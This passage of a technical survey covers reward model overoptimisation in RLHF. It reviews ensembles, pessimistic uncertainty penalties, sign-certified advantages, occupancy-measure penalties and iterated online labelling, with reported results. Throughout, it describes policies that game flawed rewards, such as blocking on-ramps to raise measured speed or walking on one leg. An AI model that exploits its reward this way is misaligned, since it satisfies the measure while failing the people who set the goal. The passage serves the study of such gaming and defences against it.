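Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit is unavoidable without outside information. Suppose every member gives a response a score of 2. Its true quality may be 2, or it may be 0, with every member wrong by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can tell them apart. Telling them apart requires either another measure of quality, such as a human check or a program that verifies the answer, or assumptions about how the errors arise.

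Their own measurements suggest that reward models share many errors even when they come from different developers. A panel of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, scored up to 32 responses per prompt. The panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, which implies an average correlation of about 0.55 between the members' errors if those errors are equally large. With one response generator, a single model overstated the quality of the chosen response by 1.19 and the panel by 0.80. With another, the overstatement was 1.27 for the single model and 0.69 for the panel. The panel improved the choice of response less, reducing the loss relative to the best available response from 1.80 to 1.62 with the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second.

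The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab had no true quality scores for this test, so they measured errors against a reward model outside the panels. They show that random errors in this reference model look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel. Reference models can be very unreliable. In a separate check, two of them had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If the reference model shared mistakes with the panel, those mistakes would be hidden and the figure would be too high.

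A second test avoids the problem by using school mathematics problems from GSM8K, where a program can check the answer. A small language model, which was right only about 3% of the time, wrote 32 answers to each problem. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among these answers on 120 test problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. The minimum and a variance penalty each reached 10.8%, which is one problem more. The best single reward model, selected on other problems, reached 7.5%. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so every method failed on most of the problems it could have got right. The test covers only mild optimisation, because choosing from 32 answers moves only about 2.5 nats from the base policy.

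The team also tried to derive a numerical guarantee for this task from their theory, but with 80 pairs of answers for estimating the error variance, the guarantee was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Merging the members into one network

Running five reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. Weight averaging takes less, because it averages the members' weights to produce a single network of ordinary size. In WARM, the best-known version, the members start from the same model and train with different settings, such as different learning rates. Averaging the weights gives exactly the same score as averaging the outputs for a linear model, but only an approximation for a deep network. The approximation works best when the members are similar, since a given weight may do different things in networks with unrelated starting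 points.

WARM therefore depends on the shared starting point that limits diversity. A merged network also outputs only one score, so it is impossible to take the minimum of several scores or penalise disagreement between them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that a WARM reward model still scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and that the share of biased responses rose during reinforcement learning.

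*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the variety inside one network. It uses a mixture of experts, in which parts of each layer exist in several versions, called experts, and a small router selects which experts process each word. Fu and Xue copy those parts of a fine-tuned language model eight times and train the copies on preferences. One expert is always active, and the router selects two, four or six of the other seven. After training, Fu and Xue merge the eight into one ordinary network by a weighted average. The expert that is always active has a weight of 0.75, and the weights for the rest are tuned on 1,000 comparisons.

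They started from a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and compared this merged model with WARM and with ensembles of four under all three rules. With four or six active experts, policies trained on the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than those trained on the alternatives. The scores still declined after their peak, so the method reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

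Merging may not have been responsible. With six active experts, the merged model's gold score peaked and then fell, while the unmerged version's score generally kept rising. The results also depended on the weight of the always-active expert. At a weight of 0.1, the gold score fell late in training while the predicted reward rose substantially. The gold model had trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so its scores may not reveal errors they all shared. On three other preference datasets, the best merged model was right for only 58% to 61% of comparisons.

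### Small networks with random initial weights

Small reward models for games and simulated robots usually start from random weights, so they don't share a pretrained network. Gleave and Irving point out that most earlier successes with ensembles came from networks of this kind. For example, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons to label on which their reward models disagreed. Gleave and Irving report that this helped the models learn more from the same number of labels in about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks.

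Networks that start from different random weights can still make the same errors. The two-room grid was a favourable case because the networks' errors were nearly independent. A robot's state is usually a short list of positions and speeds, and networks that fit the same trend in these numbers may all extend it the same way beyond the training data. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, for example, five networks could easily all learn to reward moving the spoon past the mouth.

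An ensemble also cannot supply information that the data lack. Averaging three networks did not help Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents, because averaging cannot add a missing reward, although it can lower a false one. Using the lowest score in the ensemble could hinder an agent that has to explore. In the corridor of 20 rooms, members with no data from the last rooms would give scattered scores there, and the lowest of them might keep the agent in the rooms it has already visited.

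Small networks take little compute to train, so an ensemble can have many members. Twenty would be plenty in the 1,000-behaviour example if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to only 1.9 independent members. In a simulator, researchers can measure this correlation because the true reward is available in every state. They would need to measure it in the states that a newly trained agent reaches, since members that disagree about ordinary play may still share the error that the agent finds.

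## Does penalising uncertain or unfamiliar behaviour help?

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is one estimate of how unreliable a predicted reward is. Subtracting such an estimate from the reward discourages the agent from behaviour whose reward is uncertain. Another kind of penalty depends only on how far the agent's behaviour is from the sampled data. The KL penalty works this way if the data came from the base policy.

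Penalising uncertainty and penalising distance from the base policy can have different effects. In the earlier example with 20 choices between a and b, a policy that always chooses a is 13.9 nats from the base policy, so the distance penalty is large. But if the reward model can only assign a fixed value to each a, ordinary trajectories are enough to estimate that value, and there is little uncertainty about the total reward. Conversely, a small dataset can leave a lot of uncertainty about the reward for behaviour that the base policy often produces.

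### The lowest reward that fits the data

A penalty on doubt replaces the predicted reward r with

r − kσ,

where σ is an estimate of the standard deviation of the prediction's error and k sets the degree of caution. In the example with 1,000 unjudged behaviours, k = 3 was enough to keep the agent with a judged one. The general principle is pessimism: score each policy by the lowest reward that is consistent with the data, then pick the policy whose score is highest.

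Suppose judges compare answers A and B 10,000 times and prefer A 60% of the time. They compare C with B only once, and C happens to win. If B's reward is fixed at 0, A's estimated reward is 0.41, give or take 0.04. The best fit for C's reward has no upper limit, because raising it always makes C's one win more likely, so a policy trained on the best fit chooses C. But an answer with a reward as low as −2.9 would win one comparison in 20. A cautious lower limit is therefore −2.9 for C and about 0.36 for A, and a pessimistic policy chooses A.

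Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that more data need not fix the problem. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and they estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, the usual method. The estimate converges to the true weights as the number of comparisons n grows, but only in a measure that gives little weight to features on which the compared responses rarely differed. In some cases, the policy that maximises the estimated reward stays at least 0.1 below the best policy on average, for every n above 1. Under the same coverage condition, a pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by an amount of the order of √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut this by roughly a factor of 10.

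A short argument shows what kind of coverage pessimism needs. Suppose every prediction is off by at most kσ. Then r − kσ never exceeds the true reward, so the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic score, which is at most 2kσ below the best policy's true reward. So

regret ≤ 2k × average σ on the best policy's behaviour.

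The second term in the earlier regret bound was the error on the policy that training produced. Pessimism removes that term, so the data need to cover good behaviour but not every kind of bad behaviour. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, while plain maximisation can do much worse than such a policy unless the data cover all policies.

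Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a version of DPO, assuming a finite number of prompts and responses. They train several models on separate parts of the dataset and favour responses that every model gives a reasonable probability. The method works without knowing which model wrote the responses in the data, which is useful because developers often train on outputs of proprietary systems. They report improvements over DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

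Pessimism protects against bad options that look good by chance, but it can still leave a policy rejecting good options that look bad. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case in which the starting policy is already the best available, but the option it favours is rare in the data and can lose comparisons by chance. DPO and four related methods then make the policy worse by more than 0.1, with a probability of at least 9.9%. Standard pessimistic methods have no guarantee here, because they are guaranteed only to match the best policy that the data cover. Rashidinejad and Tian propose adjusting the labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons gradually lose their influence. Combined with a pessimistic objective, this approach beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

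### Estimating doubt from a single network

All of this requires a σ. A single reward model can supply one, which saves the cost of an ensemble. The last layer of a reward model usually computes a weighted sum of features, numbers that the rest of the network derives from the prompt and response. If the features are held fixed, only the weights are uncertain. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as normally distributed around their best fit, with a narrow spread where the data constrain them tightly. In a simplified form, the variance for a response with features z is

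σ² = zᵀH⁻¹z, with H = Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the developer assumes in advance that the weights are small.

Suppose there are only two features and λ is 1. In 10,000 comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the first feature, and in 10 others they differ by 1 in the second. A response with features (1, 0) then has a σ of 0.01, one with (0, 1) has 0.30, and one with (0, 10) has 3.0. σ grows as a response moves further in a direction that few comparisons cover, which makes it a suitable basis for a penalty. But the method can detect a response as unfamiliar only if its features are unusual. If the network gives a strange response the same features as an ordinary good one, σ will be small however wrong the score is.

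Another option is to score the response many times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off (dropout), and use the spread of the scores as an estimate of uncertainty. A network can also have a second output that predicts the variance of the reward, but this mostly captures noise in the judgements. If 1,000 judges split evenly over two responses, the predicted variance may be high even though there is little doubt about how the two compare on average. On unfamiliar responses, the predicted variance is itself an extrapolation.

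*RewardUQ* (2026), a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, tested four ways of estimating uncertainty: 20 small output networks on top of one fixed language model, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout, and the Laplace approximation. The reward models started either from general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. Each method turned its estimate into an upper and a lower limit on the reward.

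The researchers measured calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap was below 0.1 for every method. The error for the limits on the predicted probabilities was below 0.01, but it includes only the amount by which a true frequency falls outside the limits, so extremely wide limits would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore also ranked the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

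The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small output networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. These two methods both rely on fixed features, and they did much better when those features came from a network that was already a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

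These results concern a fixed set of responses, and *RewardUQ* excluded reinforcement learning. An uncertainty estimate σ that is accurate on RewardBench may become less accurate once reinforcement learning has pushed a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### How large the penalty should be

Developers usually choose k, or the weight of a variance penalty, by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from the weight β of the KL penalty. They imagine an adversary who replaces the reward model's distribution over possible rewards with a worse one but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between the two. The reward that remains after the adversary's best move is

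−β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards.

With a large β the adversary can hardly change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero it gives the minimum. In the earlier example, five ensemble members scored a response 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8. The formula gives 1.70 for β = 10, 1.26 for β = 1 and 1.02 for β = 0.1, compared with a mean of 1.8 and a minimum of 0.9. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to

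μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested, except that its weight is 1/(2β) rather than a value the developer has to tune.

The shortcut can be badly wrong when the scores are far from normally distributed. For the same five scores, it gives about 0.7 with β = 1 and −9.5 with β = 0.1, although every member scored the response at least 0.9. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that it is too pessimistic at small β, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because the full formula depends on details of the distribution that cannot be determined from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

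The team concedes that it uses the same β for the policy and the adversary for convenience. As a result, a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further also makes the reward more pessimistic. At β = 0.01, the KL weight that worked for Coste and colleagues' ensembles, the variance penalty would have a weight of 50. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether sharing β works better than tuning.

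### Doubt about the direction of an update

A policy can tolerate an inaccurate score if the resulting update still goes in the right direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method based on this idea, called SignCert-PO. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one.

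The method asks how much the last layer's weights would have to change before the sign flipped. Let h be the response's features and h̄ the group's average features. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε × ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖,

and the method multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ.

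For example, suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is 1 unit from the group's average features and the second is 5 units away. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 60% of its size. The second is multiplied by −1, so training makes that response less likely instead of more likely. The method therefore shrinks the advantage when a high score depends on unusual features, and reverses it in the most fragile cases.

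Ono and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on general requests from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the two smallest policies on summaries, and apparently their counterparts on requests, while GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones. The baselines were plain reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues' variance penalty with three reward models, AdvPO and BSPO. AdvPO (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from last-layer features and optimises a pessimistic reward. BSPO (Dai and colleagues, 2025) discourages responses outside the range of the data. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that beat a reference response.

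| Task and policy | Starting model | Plain RL | Variance penalty | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
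| Requests, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though only narrowly in two. Its lead over plain reinforcement learning was largest for the smallest model, which also had the smallest reward model. AdvPO tests last-layer uncertainty in reinforcement learning, which RewardUQ did not do. It clearly beat plain reinforcement learning in four settings, tied in one and lost in one. The variance penalty did worse than plain reinforcement learning on all the summaries, in contrast to Coste and colleagues' results. Ono and colleagues built the ensemble from smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, which may have hurt it. But larger reward models did not help the 1-billion-parameter policy.

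On general requests, plain reinforcement learning left the policy worse than the model it started from. Most of the penalties brought it back to about the starting level or somewhat below. Avoiding harm is easier than getting real improvement from a flawed reward. Only SignCert-PO clearly improved on the starting model, and it did so only on the smaller model.

Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate, which would be more expensive for a developer relying on human judgements. Several of the baseline figures come from a single run. Early stopping does not seem to explain SignCert-PO's advantage, since on the smallest model it ended above the best score that plain reinforcement learning reached, at around 100 nats. But SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When the team lowered the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.01 to 0.001, the true reward collapsed with or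 without SignCert-PO.

### Why similar actions can lead to unfamiliar states

The effect of a distance penalty depends on which distance it measures. The KL penalty used in language models compares the probabilities of actions, which can miss most of the change when an agent acts over many steps. Suppose a 1,000-step episode begins next to a door that closes behind anyone who goes through. The base policy uses the door in one episode out of 1,000, while a new policy always uses it and otherwise acts identically. The divergence is 6.9 nats at the first step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.007 nats per step. Yet the new policy spends nearly all of its time in a place where the base policy spends 0.1% of its time.

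Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a more realistic example in *Correlated Proxies*, using a simulator in which a policy doses insulin for patients with diabetes. The reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They propose penalising differences between the policies' occupancy measures, which also reflect the states a policy reaches, and prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general.

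They measure the difference by the χ² divergence,

χ² = average of (μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1) over the new policy's behaviour,

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and the base policy. This is Huang and colleagues' average coverage ratio minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (predicted gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and true reward on the base policy's behaviour. The gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy.

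This holds because the predicted reward is the sum of ρ times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and changing the policy can raise its average by at most √χ² times that amount. Any predicted gain beyond this must come from an increase in the true reward.

Suppose the base policy spends half its time in states with a predicted reward of 1 and half in states with a predicted reward of 0, and a new policy spends 90% of its time in the states with reward 1. The predicted gain is 0.8 standard deviations and χ² is 0.64. If ρ is 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. In the example with the door, χ² is about 999, so for the same ρ the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain exceeds 13.8 standard deviations.

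χ² penalises behaviour that was very rare under the base policy much more strongly than KL divergence does. In the earlier example of a bad response that the base policy gives one time in a million, a KL limit of 1 nat allows the new policy to give it almost 10% of the time, while a χ² limit of 1 allows about 0.1%. For moderate changes, such as the shift from 50% to 90%, the two measures are similar in size.

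### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties in traffic control, pandemic management, insulin dosing, a chat assistant and the tomato-watering grid. They estimated the divergence between occupancy measures by training an extra network alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

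| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
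| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training made every policy worse than its base policy. Penalties on actions prevented this but produced essentially no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Occupancy penalties did better in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. They are the same in the chat task because the policy gives a single response. With a χ² penalty on occupancy, the insulin policy got about 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward.

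In the pandemic simulator, the corresponding share was only 11%. A plausible reason is that good pandemic policies differ a lot from the base policy, so a penalty that prevents exploitation also prevents most of the improvement. The results also depend on what the penalty compares. A version that compared only states, not actions, did better in the pandemic task, scoring −10.68 with χ², but in traffic it scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

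Four of the five environments had hand-written rewards with a known flaw. The traffic reward, for instance, was average speed, and the policy raised it by blocking on-ramps so that motorway traffic moved freely. Only the chat task used a learned reward model. On that task, χ² improved on the base policy by 0.57 and KL by 0.44, while results with KL varied by 0.27 between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that their definition also fits learned rewards, because a model that generalises well to new samples from the base policy will be correlated with the true reward on those samples. The theorem applies in that case, but most of the experimental evidence comes from designers' mistakes rather than from networks extrapolating beyond their data.

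The theory suggests a penalty strength that depends on ρ, and estimating ρ requires some true rewards for the base policy's behaviour. The reported figures instead use whichever of several strengths gave the highest true reward. This tuning is less of a concern because the occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual KL penalty on actions.

### Staying within the data's support

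The support of a dataset is the set of behaviours that its source could produce, however rarely. Penalising an agent only for leaving the support lets it repeat any of these behaviours constantly, even a rare one. This restricts improvement less than a penalty on distance, but it doesn't protect against an overrated response that the base policy produces one time in a million.

Dai and colleagues' BSPO is an example of this approach, and its results in Ono and colleagues' comparison were erratic. Its win rate of 78.3% was the highest of any method for summaries by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 63.1%, compared with 89.9% for plain reinforcement learning. The 63.1% figure comes from one run, and Ono and colleagues' implementation may not show the method at its best.

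When the comparisons came from other models, replacing KL with a stricter divergence from the starting policy does not solve the problem either. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that one lucky comparison can mislead DPO, and their proof also covers a variant that adds a χ² divergence term, for β up to 1/3.

### When almost everything is unfamiliar

For an agent that starts from random weights, a penalty can block the behaviour it needs to learn. Suppose a reward model has seen only the first rooms of a building, which all have a reward of 0. Two other rooms are unfamiliar, both with σ = 1. One has a true reward of 1, which the model predicts correctly. The other has a true reward of −1, but the model predicts 1.5. With k = 0.5, the scores after the penalty are 0.5 for the good room and 1.0 for the bad one, so the agent goes to the bad room. With k = 2, they are −1 and −0.5, so the agent stays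 in the familiar rooms. No value of k sends it to the good room, because the penalty lowers both scores equally.

The penalty fails here because it is the same for both rooms. It would help if σ were larger for the bad prediction than for the good one, but there is little basis for telling them apart when the data include nothing similar to either room. A penalty is more likely to help with a fine-tuned language model, because many of the responses the model could move to are familiar and the penalty only has to steer it away from the rest.

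A penalty on distance has the same problem. In the corridor of 20 rooms, the random agent's data contain nothing from the last few rooms, so a policy that regularly reaches them has a very large χ² divergence from random behaviour. If the base policy can never reach a state, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem does not apply. A person's demonstrations would provide a better reference policy, but the agent would then no longer be learning from scratch.

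Experiments have not yet shown how severe this problem is in practice. The studies by Ono and Laidlaw and their colleagues used learned reward models only to score text from fine-tuned language models. Researchers could test the problem directly by freezing a reward model for a game, training new agents on it with penalties of different strengths, and comparing the agents' true rewards. If the argument above is right, agents trained with weak penalties would still exploit the loopholes, while those trained with strong penalties would barely play.

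### Uncertainty as a bonus

The opposite rule, r + kσ, rewards the agent for going where the reward model is uncertain. *RewardUQ* lists a 2022 paper by Liang, Shu, Lee and Abbeel, *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, among the works that do this. In the building, the bonus would send the agent to both unfamiliar rooms. If people then compared clips from them, the reward model would learn that one is good and the other bad, and the bonus would shrink as the uncertainty disappeared.

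In Hahami and colleagues' framework, an optimistic version of the formula turns the uncertainty penalty of σ²/(2β) into a bonus of the same size. For example, if a response's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and β is 1, the pessimistic formula gives it 0.57 and the optimistic one gives it 1.43, compared with a mean of 1. Optimism is right if the model's uncertainty accurately describes what might be true, and pessimism is right if the policy's search may have selected the response because the model overrates it.

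The choice between a penalty and a bonus depends mainly on whether people will continue to judge the agent's behaviour. If the reward model is frozen, a bonus makes the winner's curse worse because it raises the least reliable scores, and no later judgements correct them. While people are still labelling the agent's behaviour, a penalty can do more harm than a bonus because it keeps the agent away from the behaviour that most needs a label. A developer could use both, collecting comparisons with a bonus and then training the final policy with a penalty.

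A bonus must also be based on the right kind of uncertainty. Predicted variance stays high wherever judges disagree, however many labels they provide, so an agent rewarded for it might keep returning to ambiguous cases. Disagreement within an ensemble should shrink with more data, but in Gleave and Irving's tests on summaries, using it to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues selected comparisons this way for games and simulated robots. They call the method a crude approximation and report that it seemed to impair performance in some tasks.

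Outside a simulator, visiting an unfamiliar state can do damage. An exploration bonus would reward a cooking robot for trying a poisonous ingredient if nobody had judged it yet. The robot therefore needs a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour even while labelling continues, unless people can judge a proposed or simulated action before the robot carries it out.

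## Does labelling the agent's current behaviour keep the reward model accurate?

An uncertainty penalty keeps an agent away from behaviour that nobody has judged. Online labelling lets the agent try such behaviour and then has people judge it. The loop has five steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward model for a limited time.
2. Sample behaviour from the updated policy.
3. Ask people to compare the samples.
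4. Refit the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
5. Start again with the refitted model.

In the earlier example of a building with two unfamiliar rooms, no penalty for uncertainty could send the agent to the good room, because the reward model overrated the bad room and was equally uncertain about both. Without a penalty, the agent enters the bad room first. After people judge what happens there, the predicted reward for that room falls and the agent goes to the good one.

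The loop can also correct many errors in turn. In the example with 1,000 unjudged behaviours, the agent starts with the one predicted at about 3.2. Suppose each round of labels corrects the prediction for one behaviour. About 136 of the 1,000 have predictions above 1.1, the highest prediction for a judged behaviour, so the agent settles on a judged behaviour after about 136 rounds. The other 864 predictions are still wrong, but they are too low for the agent to choose those behaviours. The loop works without advance estimates of how uncertain each prediction is, because training leads the agent to the errors that affect its choice. In a real network, correcting one prediction also changes the predictions for similar behaviour, which may greatly reduce the number of rounds but can also introduce new errors.

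The loop does not correct predictions that are too low. If one of the 1,000 behaviours had a true reward of 2 and a predicted reward of 0.5, the agent would never choose it, so nobody would judge it. An uncertainty bonus or some random exploration could help.

If every sample from the current policy exploits the same error in the reward model, comparing those samples with each other gives no information about how bad the exploit is. A comparison is informative if one sample contains the exploit and the other does not, so it helps to include samples from an earlier policy, as the 2020 project on Reddit summaries did.

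### Updating the rewards an agent has stored

Depending on the training algorithm, an agent can keep learning from an error after people have corrected it in the reward model. On-policy algorithms learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it, so their rewards are always recent. Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. They need less experience in total, but each stored reward comes from the reward model as it was when the experience was collected.

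Suppose the buffer holds a million steps, and 50,000 of them show an exploit that the old reward model scored at 5. After training on new labels, the reward model scores the exploit at −1. If the agent adds 10,000 steps between reward model updates, it can take up to 100 updates for new experience to push the outdated rewards out of the buffer. Until then, the agent still trains partly on the old score of 5.

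Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept stored rewards up to date by recomputing every reward in the buffer each time they updated the reward model. This relabelling requires no human judgement. Human labels on the agent's current behaviour correct the reward model, and relabelling passes the correction on to the agent. If the reward model is still wrong, relabelling spreads its error over the whole buffer.

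The team tested the technique on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk from 1,400 comparisons judged by a program. Over ten runs, relabelling improved performance significantly. Performance rose further when the agent first spent 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward for reaching states far from those it had already visited. The first comparisons then showed more varied behaviour than random movements would have produced.

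With both techniques and 1,400 comparisons, agents matched the performance of agents trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. They also matched it in six robot-arm manipulation tasks. This is encouraging for agents trained from scratch, though the judge knew the true reward. Each agent also trained alongside its reward model, so the result does not show that a new agent could learn from the final reward model.

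Lee and colleagues also judged behaviour themselves. An agent trained on a hand-written reward for walking got the maximum score while using only one leg. They used 200 of their own comparisons of one-second clips to train an agent to walk on both legs.

### Continuous labelling or large batches

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout the training of their language models. They trained the reward model once before the policy's training began and 19 more times during it, each time on all the labels collected so far. If labels arrived too slowly, the program paused the policy's training.

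The evidence that online labels helped is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports a 71% preference for Reddit summaries from the policy trained with online labels, but the table of results gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. In that table, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts. More labels should not make a policy worse, so a gap of 10 points from an even split can probably arise by chance. The advantage of online labels is only slightly larger, at 14 to 15 points. For news articles, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries was also higher with online labels, at 28.7 compared with 25.6, but the team warned that this gap could be largely noise.

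Continuous labelling was also hard to run. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels had often already been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training a reward model, freezing it while training the policy, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy. Bai and colleagues later used repeated rounds for their chat assistant, partly because their reward model had seen too few high-scoring responses.

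Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied such rounds under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model judged the responses of a 410-million-parameter policy, and most learned reward models had 70 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the researchers added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most results are averages over eight runs.

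In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level of about zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from the base policy. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept a positive gold score even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Part of this improvement could come from having more data, since pooling all four rounds gives 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. However, one version trained its reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons and also avoided the collapse. It had the same number of labels as the first round's reward model, but they were for responses from a trained policy. This is good evidence that it matters which responses are labelled as well as how many, although this version had only four runs. Pooling all the comparisons worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

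Wolf and colleagues also tried to reuse earlier reward models instead of earlier data. Averaging the scores or the weights of the models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, taking either the mean or the minimum of the scores gave results close to those from pooling the data.

Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the base policy every time, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their responses had become less varied, so later training had fewer different responses to learn from. Starting partway between the old starting policy and the trained policy gave steady improvement on average,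 but the worst runs still did not recover.

Some overoptimisation remained even in the fourth round. The team compared the full distributions of predicted and gold rewards, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the distributions moved closer together and then apart as the policy moved further away. The new labels therefore extended the region where the reward model was accurate, but the policy could still leave it.

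### A new reward model after every 64 labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind returned to continuous labelling, at much shorter intervals. They fine-tuned a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. In place of human judges, they used a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements. It chose between responses randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

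Each round begins with 64 prompts. The policy writes 16 responses to each, and the simulated judge compares two of them. The program updates the reward model with the judge's 64 choices, and the policy then takes two training steps. One uses the pairs that the judge compared, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The other uses high- and low-scoring responses to 64 new prompts, which the judge never sees.

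The training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats the other one, minus one half. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance against B, A gets 0.3 and B gets −0.3. A penalty also keeps the policy near a moving average of its recent weights. Because this average moves with the policy, the penalty limits sudden changes but does not tie the policy to its starting point.

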